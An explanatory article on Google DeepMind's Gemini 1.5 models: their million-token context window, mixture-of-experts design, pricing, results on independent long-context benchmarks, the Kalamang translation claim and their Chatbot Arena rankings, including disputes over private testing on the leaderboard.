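# Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash: the million-token context window and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework

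## What were the Gemini 1.5 models, and what was new about them?

Gemini 1.5 is a family of large language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in 2024. Its main members were Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller and faster Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the still smaller Flash-8B. Pro and Flash accepted images, audio and video as well as text. They stood out for how much material a user could put into a single prompt, up to one million tokens and later two million for Pro. In May 2024, as the models were reaching the public, Google DeepMind also published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for detecting and containing dangerous capabilities in future models.

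### From 32,000 tokens to a million

A token is a unit of text, image, audio or video that a model processes. In text, it is often a word or part of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents and the earlier turns of a conversation all have to fit inside it. A developer whose document was too long for the window had to summarise it, split it up, or build a search system to pick out the relevant passages.

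Gemini 1.0, which Google launched in December 2023, had a context window of 32,000 tokens, or a little over 20,000 words. On 15 February 2024, *Our next-generation model*, by Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard window of 128,000 tokens. A limited group of developers and business customers could try a window of up to one million tokens in a private preview. Google had also tested a window of ten million tokens in its research but never turned it into a product. In a post for developers on the same day, Google (2024) put the previous record for a publicly available model at 200,000 tokens, which was a fifth of the preview's maximum but more than the standard window.

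According to Pichai and Hassabis, a million-token window holds over 700,000 words, one hour of video, 11 hours of audio or over 30,000 lines of code. The word count matches Google's usual ratio of words to tokens. Video fills the window fastest. 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024) reports that six minutes of video take more than 100,000 tokens. At launch, AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers, cut each video into frames and dropped the sound. The code figure is approximate, because one demonstration in their announcement used a prompt of more than 100,000 lines.

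Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mid-size model that performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model until then, while using less computing power. Pichai and Hassabis also reported that it found a fact planted in long inputs 99% of the time, and that it learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar manual in the prompt.

### Mixture of experts

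Google attributed the model's efficiency to a new mixture-of-experts design. Gemini is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each of its layers revises in two steps. In the first step, attention, each token draws information from other tokens in the input. In the second, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. An ordinary transformer sends every token through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token.

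The router is a small trained network. It takes the list of numbers for one token and computes a score for each expert. It keeps the highest-scoring few, commonly one or two, and converts their scores into weights. Only those experts process the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results, so with two experts, the output for a token x is g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x), where the g's are the weights and the E's the experts. The token then moves to the next layer, where another router selects experts for it. The routers and experts learn how to divide the work during training, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

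If a layer has 16 experts and uses two per token, the model can store what it has learned in all 16 but does only an eighth of the feed-forward computation that using all of them would require for each token. Google told developers that the system routes "your request" to a group of experts. This is a simplification, because the earlier Google designs that Pichai and Hassabis cite as forerunners, such as the Switch Transformer, route each token separately. Neither announcement gave the number of experts or the size of the model.

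This saving is the same for each token whether the prompt is short or long. Every router still has to process each token in a million-token prompt, and the experts don't reduce the computation needed for attention, which is where a longer prompt adds the most computation.

### Why long inputs are expensive

In standard attention, the model relates every token to every other, so the attention computation grows with the square of the input length. A prompt of 32,000 tokens has about one billion pairs of tokens, while a prompt of 1,000,000 tokens is 31.25 times as long and has one trillion pairs, about 977 times as many. Total computation grows by less than that because the feed-forward computation grows only in proportion to length, but attention takes a larger share of the total as the prompt gets longer.

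Memory is the other constraint. While a model writes its answer, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A hypothetical model (not Gemini) with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 in each layer, and 2 bytes per number would need 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 245,760 bytes, per token. A prompt of 32,000 tokens would then take up about 8 GB, and a prompt of one million about 246 GB. Each user's prompt needs its own memory, in addition to the memory for the model itself.

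How Google met these demands remains largely unknown. Pichai and Hassabis credited "a series of machine learning innovations" but did not describe them. A day later, Gartenberg (2024) quoted several members of the project team in *What is a long context window?*, an article on Google's site. Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, said that the original plan was 128,000 tokens and that he had suggested a million as an ambitious goal. Denis Teplyashin, an engineer, described a series of breakthroughs that took the team from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then to one million and ten million. They did not name the techniques. Savinov said that ten million tokens came close to the "thermal limit" of Google's AI chips, its Tensor Processing Units. Gartenberg also wrote that the full million-token window was computationally intensive and still needed work to reduce delays.

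Outsiders have guessed that Gemini uses a form of attention whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the input length. Google has published one such method for a different family, its open Gemma 4 models, released in 2026. These models alternate between full attention and local attention, in which a token attends only to its neighbours. According to a technical guide, *Primers • Gemma 4*, a local window of w tokens reduces a layer's computation on n tokens from the order of n² to the order of n × w. With a million tokens and a local window of 4,000, for example, a local layer would process 250 times fewer pairs. The full-attention layers still require the full computation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a context window of up to 256,000 tokens for the family, well short of a million. Gemma 4 also came out two years after Gemini 1.5, so it is weak evidence about how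 the older models worked.

### The releases

Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash at its developer conference on 14 May 2024. Hassabis (2024), in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, presented it as a model for users who needed faster and cheaper responses. Google made it by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the larger 1.5 Pro. In the usual form of distillation, the large model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the small model until its probabilities are close to those. The small model learns more this way than from the text alone, because it gets the large model's estimate of all the plausible continuations, not only the one in the text. Hassabis did not say which form Google used.

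Flash launched with the one-million-token window. On the same day, Google opened a waitlist for a version of 1.5 Pro with two million tokens, enough for about 1.4 million words or two hours of video. *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024) announced the opening of this version to all developers on 27 June.

Most of the dates below come from Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the interface developers use to access the models from their programs. The changelog lists Flash in preview on 10 May, four days before the public announcement.

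| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Announcement of 1.5 Pro; private preview of the one-million-token window |
| 9 April 2024 | 1.5 Pro in preview in the API |
| 14 May 2024 | Announcement of 1.5 Flash; waitlist for two million tokens in 1.5 Pro |
| 23 May 2024 | General availability of Pro and Flash, in versions numbered 001 |
| 18 June 2024 | Context caching |
| 27 June 2024 | Two million tokens in 1.5 Pro for all developers |
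| 27 August 2024 | Flash-8B as an experimental model |
| 24 September 2024 | Version 002 of Pro and Flash |
| 3 October 2024 | Flash-8B as a stable model for production use |
| 29 September 2025 | Shutdown notice for Pro, Flash and Flash-8B |

"Gemini 1.5 Pro" referred to several different models over the year, so a test result from March 2024 may not apply to the version developers were using in October.

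Google retired the 1.5 models in stages. Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, kept each numbered version available for exactly one year, ending the 001 versions on 24 May 2025 and the 002 versions on 24 September 2025. Five days later, the API changelog listed the remaining 1.5 models as shut down. Google never released the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so outside researchers can no longer rerun the 2024 tests.

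### What a long prompt cost

In May 2024 Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for 1.5 Pro prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and $7 per million for longer prompts. A million-token prompt therefore cost $7, twenty times as much as a 100,000-token prompt at 35 cents, though it was only ten times as long. Flash's rates were a tenth of Pro's, at 35 cents per million tokens for the shorter prompts and 70 cents for the longer ones.

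The charge applied to every request. A lawyer who loaded a million tokens of case files and asked twenty questions in separate requests would have paid for the files twenty times, $140 in total, before any charge for the answers. Google's remedy was context caching. Velloso and Woodward (2024) explained in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* that developers would have to send large files and other repeated parts of a prompt only once. Caching helps only with later prompts that reuse the same material.

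Prices since then have moved in different directions for small and large models. AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions, listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 30 cents per million input tokens in November 2026, less than half of what Flash cost for long prompts in 2024. The most capable models can do far more than 1.5 Pro could, but filling their context windows is still not cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version. The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, also lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8, but the rate doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. The longest input it accepts, 922,000 tokens, therefore costs almost $15.

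In March 2026 Anthropic began charging its standard rate across the full million-token context window of two models (Willison, 2026), while Google and OpenAI still charged more above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens respectively. The cost of rereading has dropped much further. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for material already in its cache, a fortieth of the ordinary price, so the lawyer's later questions would now add very little to the bill.

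### Window sizes since

Other companies took about two years to catch up. AI Central's newsletter article *The million token models* reports that five leading models reached one million tokens in a single quarter in early 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits.

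Google has since gone back from a two-million-token window to one million. Google Cloud's table of current models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the Gemini 4 series, lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens for each, about half of what 1.5 Pro offered in June 2024. The company had planned to return to the larger size. It advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro with two million tokens "coming soon", as FutureSearch recalled in *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026), but the model stayed at one million. The output limit has grown instead, from 65,536 tokens in the Gemini 3 models to 1,048,576 in the Gemini 4 models, which produce long answers in segments that share the window with the prompt.

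Meta's Llama 4 Scout has an advertised window of ten million tokens, the length that Google tested in 2024. AI Central reports that in independent tests its recall weakened beyond one million. Many users have much smaller windows. According to AI Toolbox, people without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens in Google's Gemini app, the same as Gemini 1.0 had in 2023.

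## How well could the models use a million tokens?

The size of a context window determines how much a model can accept, but not how reliably the model finds and combines the information in it. Google cited a near-perfect score on a search test and the translation of Kalamang using a grammar book as evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could use a million tokens.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a model can find one planted fact in a long input. In the best-known version, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the tester fills the prompt with essays by the investor Paul Graham, inserts an unrelated sentence about San Francisco, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then varies the sentence's position and the prompt's length to find where in the window the model fails.

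Pichai and Hassabis reported a 99% success rate for 1.5 Pro on inputs of up to a million tokens. Google Cloud later reported a rate above 99.7% for text, video and audio, and described the test as internal. The result shows that the model could draw on information from any part of its window.

The needle test leaves a good deal untested. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on claims about whole novels, raises three objections to it: the evidence is only about a sentence long, the needle is unrelated to the text around it and so is easier to find, and the task is too artificial to predict performance on real ones. A lawyer with a million tokens of case files may need to connect a date in one document with a payment in another, or to find signs of fraud in a letter that never uses the word.

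Google also tried a version with 100 needles, according to a post by Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, quoted in *The One and a Half Gemini*. Retrieving 100 facts is harder than retrieving one, but the model still doesn't have to reason from one fact to another.

### Needles among look-alikes

*Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) tested 17 models on lists of paired random 32-character identifiers, each pair a key and its value, so the target pair looked like all the others. In the simplest task, the prompt gave one key and asked for its value. The paper used five lists of each length and placed the target pair at eleven depths in each, for 55 questions per length. In the threading task, the value for one key was itself a key elsewhere in the list, and the model had to follow a chain of 2 to 25 such steps and give the last value.

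The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Roberts and colleagues measured length in the tokens of Llama 3.1, a Meta model. The longest haystack contained about 12,000 pairs and was 630,000 of these tokens long, or about 900,000 Gemini tokens.

| Length (Llama 3.1 tokens) | 1.5 Pro, one needle | 1.5 Flash, one needle | 1.5 Pro, threading | 1.5 Flash, threading |
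|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 57.8 | 46.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| 128,000 | 96.4 | 89.1 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| 250,000 | 76.4 | 74.5 | – | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | 45.5 | 34.5 | – | 1.1 |
| 630,000 | 30.9 | 32.7 | – | 0.6 |

Near the million-token mark, 1.5 Pro failed more than two thirds of the simplest lookups. The most likely reason for the gap between this and Google's 99% is that a random identifier among 12,000 pairs is harder to pick out than a sentence about San Francisco in a collection of essays. Few real documents are as uniform as a list of random identifiers, so the result is more relevant to searching a large log file than to reading a long book. The test also used a preview version from May 2024, and Google released a newer version that September.

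Roberts and colleagues also calculated an effective context length, the input length in characters up to which a model performs a given task with at least 75% accuracy. For single lookups at the least favourable depth, 1.5 Pro's effective length was 315,000 characters, or 13% of its two-million-token window. This was still the longest of any model in the study, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which reached 75% accuracy across its whole window of 309,000 characters.

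For five-step threads, 1.5 Pro's effective length was zero. The model solved little more than half of the threads even in a list of 1,200 tokens, so length was only part of the problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better at that length, solving 75% and 78%, but at 128,000 tokens they solved only 7% and 6%, compared with 23% for 1.5 Pro. The prompts told the models to write only the final value, so they had to follow the chain without noting the intermediate steps. Models that can reason in writing before they answer would probably do better. Roberts and colleagues did not run 1.5 Pro on the threading task in haystacks longer than 128,000 tokens. A single run of one task on the most expensive models could cost hundreds of dollars.

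### RULER and NoLiMa

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of 13 tasks from researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, produced the independent result most favourable to Google. Some of the tasks are needle tests with several needles or with decoys. In others the model must trace a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on), pick out the most frequent words in a long list, or answer a question using a paragraph hidden among irrelevant ones. The word-counting tasks stand in for summarising, because the answer depends on much of the input.

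Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first among 17 models. Its average score was 96.7% at 4,000 tokens and 94.4% at 128,000, while GPT-4's fell from 96.6% to 81.2%. Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it scored above 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. 1.5 Pro was still above that threshold at 128,000 tokens, the longest length they tested. Three other models with advertised windows of a million tokens had effective lengths of 64,000, 16,000 and under 4,000.

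This is good evidence that 1.5 Pro could actually use long contexts. But the tests stopped at about 125,000 tokens, below the lengths at which *Needle Threading* found the steep decline. Hsieh and colleagues also chose tasks that most models did well on at 4,000 tokens, and they suggested trying Gemini on a harder version.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) revealed a different weakness at much shorter lengths, using needles that share almost no words with the question. For example, the haystack might contain the sentence that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching, because it can't simply look for the word "Dresden".

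1.5 Pro scored 92.6% on short inputs but 48.2% at 32,000 tokens, the full window of Gemini 1.0. Flash scored 28.6% at that length. GPT-4o fell less, from 99.3% to 69.7%. 1.5 Pro's effective length, the longest input at which it kept at least 85% of its short-input score, was 2,000 tokens, a thousandth of its window.

So 1.5 Pro had an effective length of over 128,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. The benchmarks use different thresholds for effective length, but their tasks differ far more, so a model's effective length means little without the task used to measure it. A user could have trusted 1.5 Pro to find a clause by its wording in a long contract, but had less reason to trust it to find every passage that bore on the clause only by implication, even in a fifty-page document.

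### Later models

Google DeepMind was itself working on harder tests. VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Michelangelo benchmark reveals limitations of long context LLMs* describes three that the company's researchers ran on ten models, with inputs of up to a million tokens. Gemini models did best on one of them, MRCR, where a model must reproduce a specific passage from earlier in a long conversation.

A second version of MRCR became one of the targets for the next generation of models. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reported that the 2.5 models did much better than the 1.5 models on MRCR and on LOFT, a test of difficult retrieval. In one demonstration, 2.5 Pro recalled a one-second event from a 46-minute video. Unlike the 1.5 models, the 2.5 models can also reason at length before answering, which should help with tasks like threading.

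Finding the right passage may not be enough, however. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that LLMs perform worse on long inputs even when retrieval is perfect.

Researchers were still using NoLiMa's design in late 2026. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends it to inputs of a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000, though it scores 75.4% at 32,000 tokens on a more conventional question-answering task. The paper proposes adjusting how a model encodes the positions of tokens, which raised the NoLiMa score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens.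 These results show that the problem persists in small models with much longer windows than they can use well. Both models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and their scores don't indicate how Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

Google's second result concerned in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. The test used Kalamang, a language spoken by about 130 people on islands off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. So little Kalamang text is online that a model could hardly have learned the language in training. The benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, by Tanzer and colleagues, gives a model a 500-page Kalamang grammar by the linguist Eline Visser and asks it to translate sentences. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that 1.5 Pro translated English into Kalamang "at a similar level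 to a person learning from the same content."

A grammar book contains explanations, such as a paragraph on how the language marks the object of a verb, and example sentences with English translations, such as *Bal se sorat koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish." In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two the model was learning from. They separated Visser's book by hand into explanations and examples, gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and scored the translations with chrF++, which measures the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

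| Material in the prompt | Length (words, approx.) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples alone | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations alone | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues put the same examples into a tidier format. For scale, they cite research on a closely related score, where it took a difference of about three points for 90% of people to agree that one system was better.

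The last row weakens the case for the long-context approach most. Prompting with example sentences found by a simple search for similar words produced better Kalamang translations than prompting with the whole book, using less than a hundredth of the text. A large language model wasn't necessary either. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model, NLLB, on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost level with Gemini given the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

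### Vocabulary or grammar?

Although the explanations taught the model little, they raised its score from 11.0 to 22.6 on their own. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanatory paragraphs mention many Kalamang words along with their meanings. For each of 17 settings, they calculated what share of the different words in the correct translations appeared in the prompt. For translation into Kalamang, this coverage was 35.0% with the explanations, 41.4% with the examples and 45.7% with the whole book, and the scores rose in the same order. Across the settings, a straight line based on coverage alone accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

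The fit is close, but it can't prove that the explanations contributed only vocabulary. Three of the 17 settings had no coverage and very low scores, and such extreme points can make the fit look better than it is for the other settings.

One of the study's comparisons also complicates the conclusion. Many of the book's examples come with a gloss, a word-by-word key to meaning and grammar that marks, say, which noun is the object. Flash scored 26.6 when translating into Kalamang with the plain sentence pairs and 33.7 with the glosses included. A gloss is partly a grammatical analysis, so Flash may have used grammar when it was attached to a sentence, even if it got little from paragraphs of description.

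Two other experiments fit this reading. Aycock and colleagues wrote a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features from a linguistic database and added it to the book's examples. Flash was better with this prompt than with the whole book at telling genuine Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and at writing glosses itself. The summary did not consistently improve translation.

The researchers repeated the translation test in Nepali and Guarani, using a standard set of 1,012 sentences. Gemini had seen some text in both languages during training. The examples again matched or beat the whole book. Translations into Guarani were worse with the whole book than with no material at all, scoring 22.2 against 26.6.

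### How much of Google's claim survives

Aycock and colleagues also criticised the benchmark behind Google's comparison with a person. Its test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences for each direction of translation, where translation researchers normally use at least 500. Aycock and colleagues combined the two sets into one of 100. The human learner may have learned Kalamang from the test sentences while taking the test, which would make the human score a poor measure of what the book alone can teach. For the Gemini evaluation, a person who was not fluent in Kalamang rated both the model's translations and their own, which could have biased the ratings either way.

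These objections weaken the claim that the model matched a person, but Aycock and colleagues did not test that claim directly. They did not test a human learner themselves, and they used 1.5 Flash because 1.5 Pro cost too much. The larger model may have benefited more from the explanations.

Their results also confirm part of what Google reported. Flash's score for translating into Kalamang tripled with the book in the prompt, so the dispute is only over how the model learned. But the translations remained poor. Even the best Kalamang scores, from prompts that added a word list and 400 more translated sentences, stayed below 50, far short of Flash's scores on the same sentences in Dutch, German, French and Spanish. Given a sentence that means "He has a kidney-disease", Flash answered "You are very kind" with no material, "He is sick" with the examples, and "He/She is not sick" with the whole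 book.

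## How did Gemini 1.5 rank on Chatbot Arena, and what did that show?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS ran in 2024, chose which of two answers they preferred, whereas long-context tests score a model against known answers. On 1 August 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first Gemini model to lead the site's ranking.

### How votes become ratings

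A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two models, shown side by side as Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard.

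By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a single rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other. Leaving ties aside, a model whose rating is d points higher than its opponent's has an expected win rate of

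1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. The Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that have never been matched directly by using their results against shared opponents.

Each rating has a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. On the Arena's first leaderboard for questions about images, which LMSYS (2024) published that June, 1.5 Pro was rated 1171 and GPT-4 Turbo 1167. Their intervals overlapped, so both ranked third. The ranking rule favors models with few votes, because their wider intervals overlap with those of more rivals.

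Chiang and colleagues also report that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes. But the average prompt was only 95 tokens long, about a ten-thousandth of Gemini 1.5's million-token window, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. An Arena rank therefore provides almost no evidence of how well a model handles long documents.

### From second place to first

In late May 2024, LMSYS announced that 1.5 Pro and Gemini Advanced, Google's paid chatbot, ranked second, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that 1.5 Flash ranked ninth. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a blog post that quotes the announcement, found Flash's result more impressive in many ways, because every model above it was considerably larger and came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *Google's Gemini quietly strengthens, rapidly narrowing the gap with GPT-4o* (2024) reported the same ranks on 30 May and added that Pro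 and Advanced took the top two places in the Chinese-language ranking.

On the June image leaderboard Pro was third and Flash fifth. GPT-4o led Pro there by 55 points, an expected win rate of 58%.

The experimental version that took first place on 1 August was called 0801, after its release date. Slashdot's *Google Gemini 1.5 Pro Leaps Ahead In AI Race, Challenging GPT-4o* (2024) reports a rating of 1300 for 0801, compared with 1286 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0801 rating was based on about 12,000 votes. A week later, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, told developers that 0801 had also come first for prompts with images.

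Its lead lasted about two weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that a new version of GPT-4o took first place in mid-August with a rating of 1314, a day after Google had mentioned Gemini's first place during a product launch. By then 0801's rating had settled at 1297.

Google replaced both models with new experimental 0827 versions at the end of the month. Flash climbed from 23rd place to sixth, according to VentureBeat's *Google drops stronger and significantly improved experimental Gemini models*. The older Flash had been ninth in May, so it had lost 14 places over the summer, presumably as newer models arrived. The new Pro shared second place with 0801. Neowin's *Google announces three new Gemini 1.5 models with significant improvements* reported that the new Pro also rose to fourth in coding and that Flash-8B matched Meta's much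 larger Llama 3 70B.

In September, Pro 0827 had a rating of 1299, nearly the same rating that had put 0801 in first place. Three OpenAI models were now ahead of it, led by o1-preview at 1355, according to the copy of the leaderboard in Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*

### What a 14-point lead means

By the formula, 0801's 14-point lead over GPT-4o meant it would win only about 52% of their contests. The lead was probably not due to chance. In the September table, a model with about 10,000 votes had an interval of five or six points on either side of its rating, and 0801 had slightly more votes than that.

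Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain over its own earlier version was larger. The earlier version had a rating of 1261, according to The Digital Insider's *Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro dethrones GPT-4o*. A gain of 39 points means the newer version beats the older one about 56% of the time, which is still a modest advantage on any single question.

The overall rating averages over everything visitors asked, and 0801 did less well on technical questions. The Arena placed it between third and fifth in coding, and between second and fifth on hard prompts in English. Its overall rank therefore gave programmers choosing a model that August little reason to prefer it.

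Businesses also had reason not to build on 0801. Google offered it for testing and feedback, and planned to redirect all requests for it to the newer version from 3 September, about a month after 0801 came out. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote that the production versions released in September built on the experimental releases, but that doesn't mean they were the same models.

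### Length and formatting

Visitors may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out, whether or not it is better. LMSYS tested this in *Does style matter?*, published on 28 August 2024, by adding four features of each pair of answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and rates the models as if their answers had been alike in these respects.

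For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 0.249. Lists came second at 0.031, one-eighth as large.

The table shows how the ranks changed. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
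|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 0827 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 0801 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 0827 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 18 | – | – |

The experimental Pro models stayed in second place overall after the adjustment for style, so style doesn't explain their high rank. But it may explain part of 0801's lead over the May version of GPT-4o, which 0801 had overtaken at the start of the month. With the adjustment, that version rose from fifth to tie 0801 for second. Flash's rank depended more on style and fell three places, but OpenAI's small model, GPT-4o mini, fell five.

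Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledged that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more likely to be right, so the adjustment could remove credit the model deserves. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

The Arena has kept finding such influences. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from a new type of contest favoured whichever model appeared on the left. The Arena corrected for this in the same way, by adding position to the calculation.

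### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a more serious criticism, based on data from two million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that some companies anonymously tested many versions of a model on the Arena before a release and published only the version they chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the Arena.

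This can inflate a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Every measured rating contains some luck, so the highest of ten is likely to be one of the luckier ones. The expected value of the highest rating is therefore greater than the expected value of any one version's rating.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Nearly all of Google's were Gemini models. They had no count for the summer of 2024, so there is no direct evidence that Google chose 0801 from a larger group. But they did point to a suspicious week that November, when an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI regained it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook it on the 21st. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models from scratch within a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once.

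How much a company gains by this is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical response, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. In its general reply, Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it disappears as new votes come in.

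Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company can exploit that noise by publishing the better result. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model came out 38 points apart. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help companies find their best model.

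Even Arena's own figure of 11 points is most of 0801's 14-point lead over GPT-4o. But that figure assumes 50 versions and a quarter as many votes as 0801 had, so such luck could hardly explain the whole lead.

Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it published scores only for models open to the public. Willison found Arena's first response disappointing because it did not address the cherry-picking. Arena later promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

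### Unequal access to data

Every contest also gives a company real users' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

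To test how much such data might help, they trained a model on different mixtures. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, when the mixture had no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it, but it improved little on other kinds of task. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise with human voters. The experiment makes it plausible that a company could train a model specifically for the Arena, but it isn't evidence that Google did so with Gemini 1.5.

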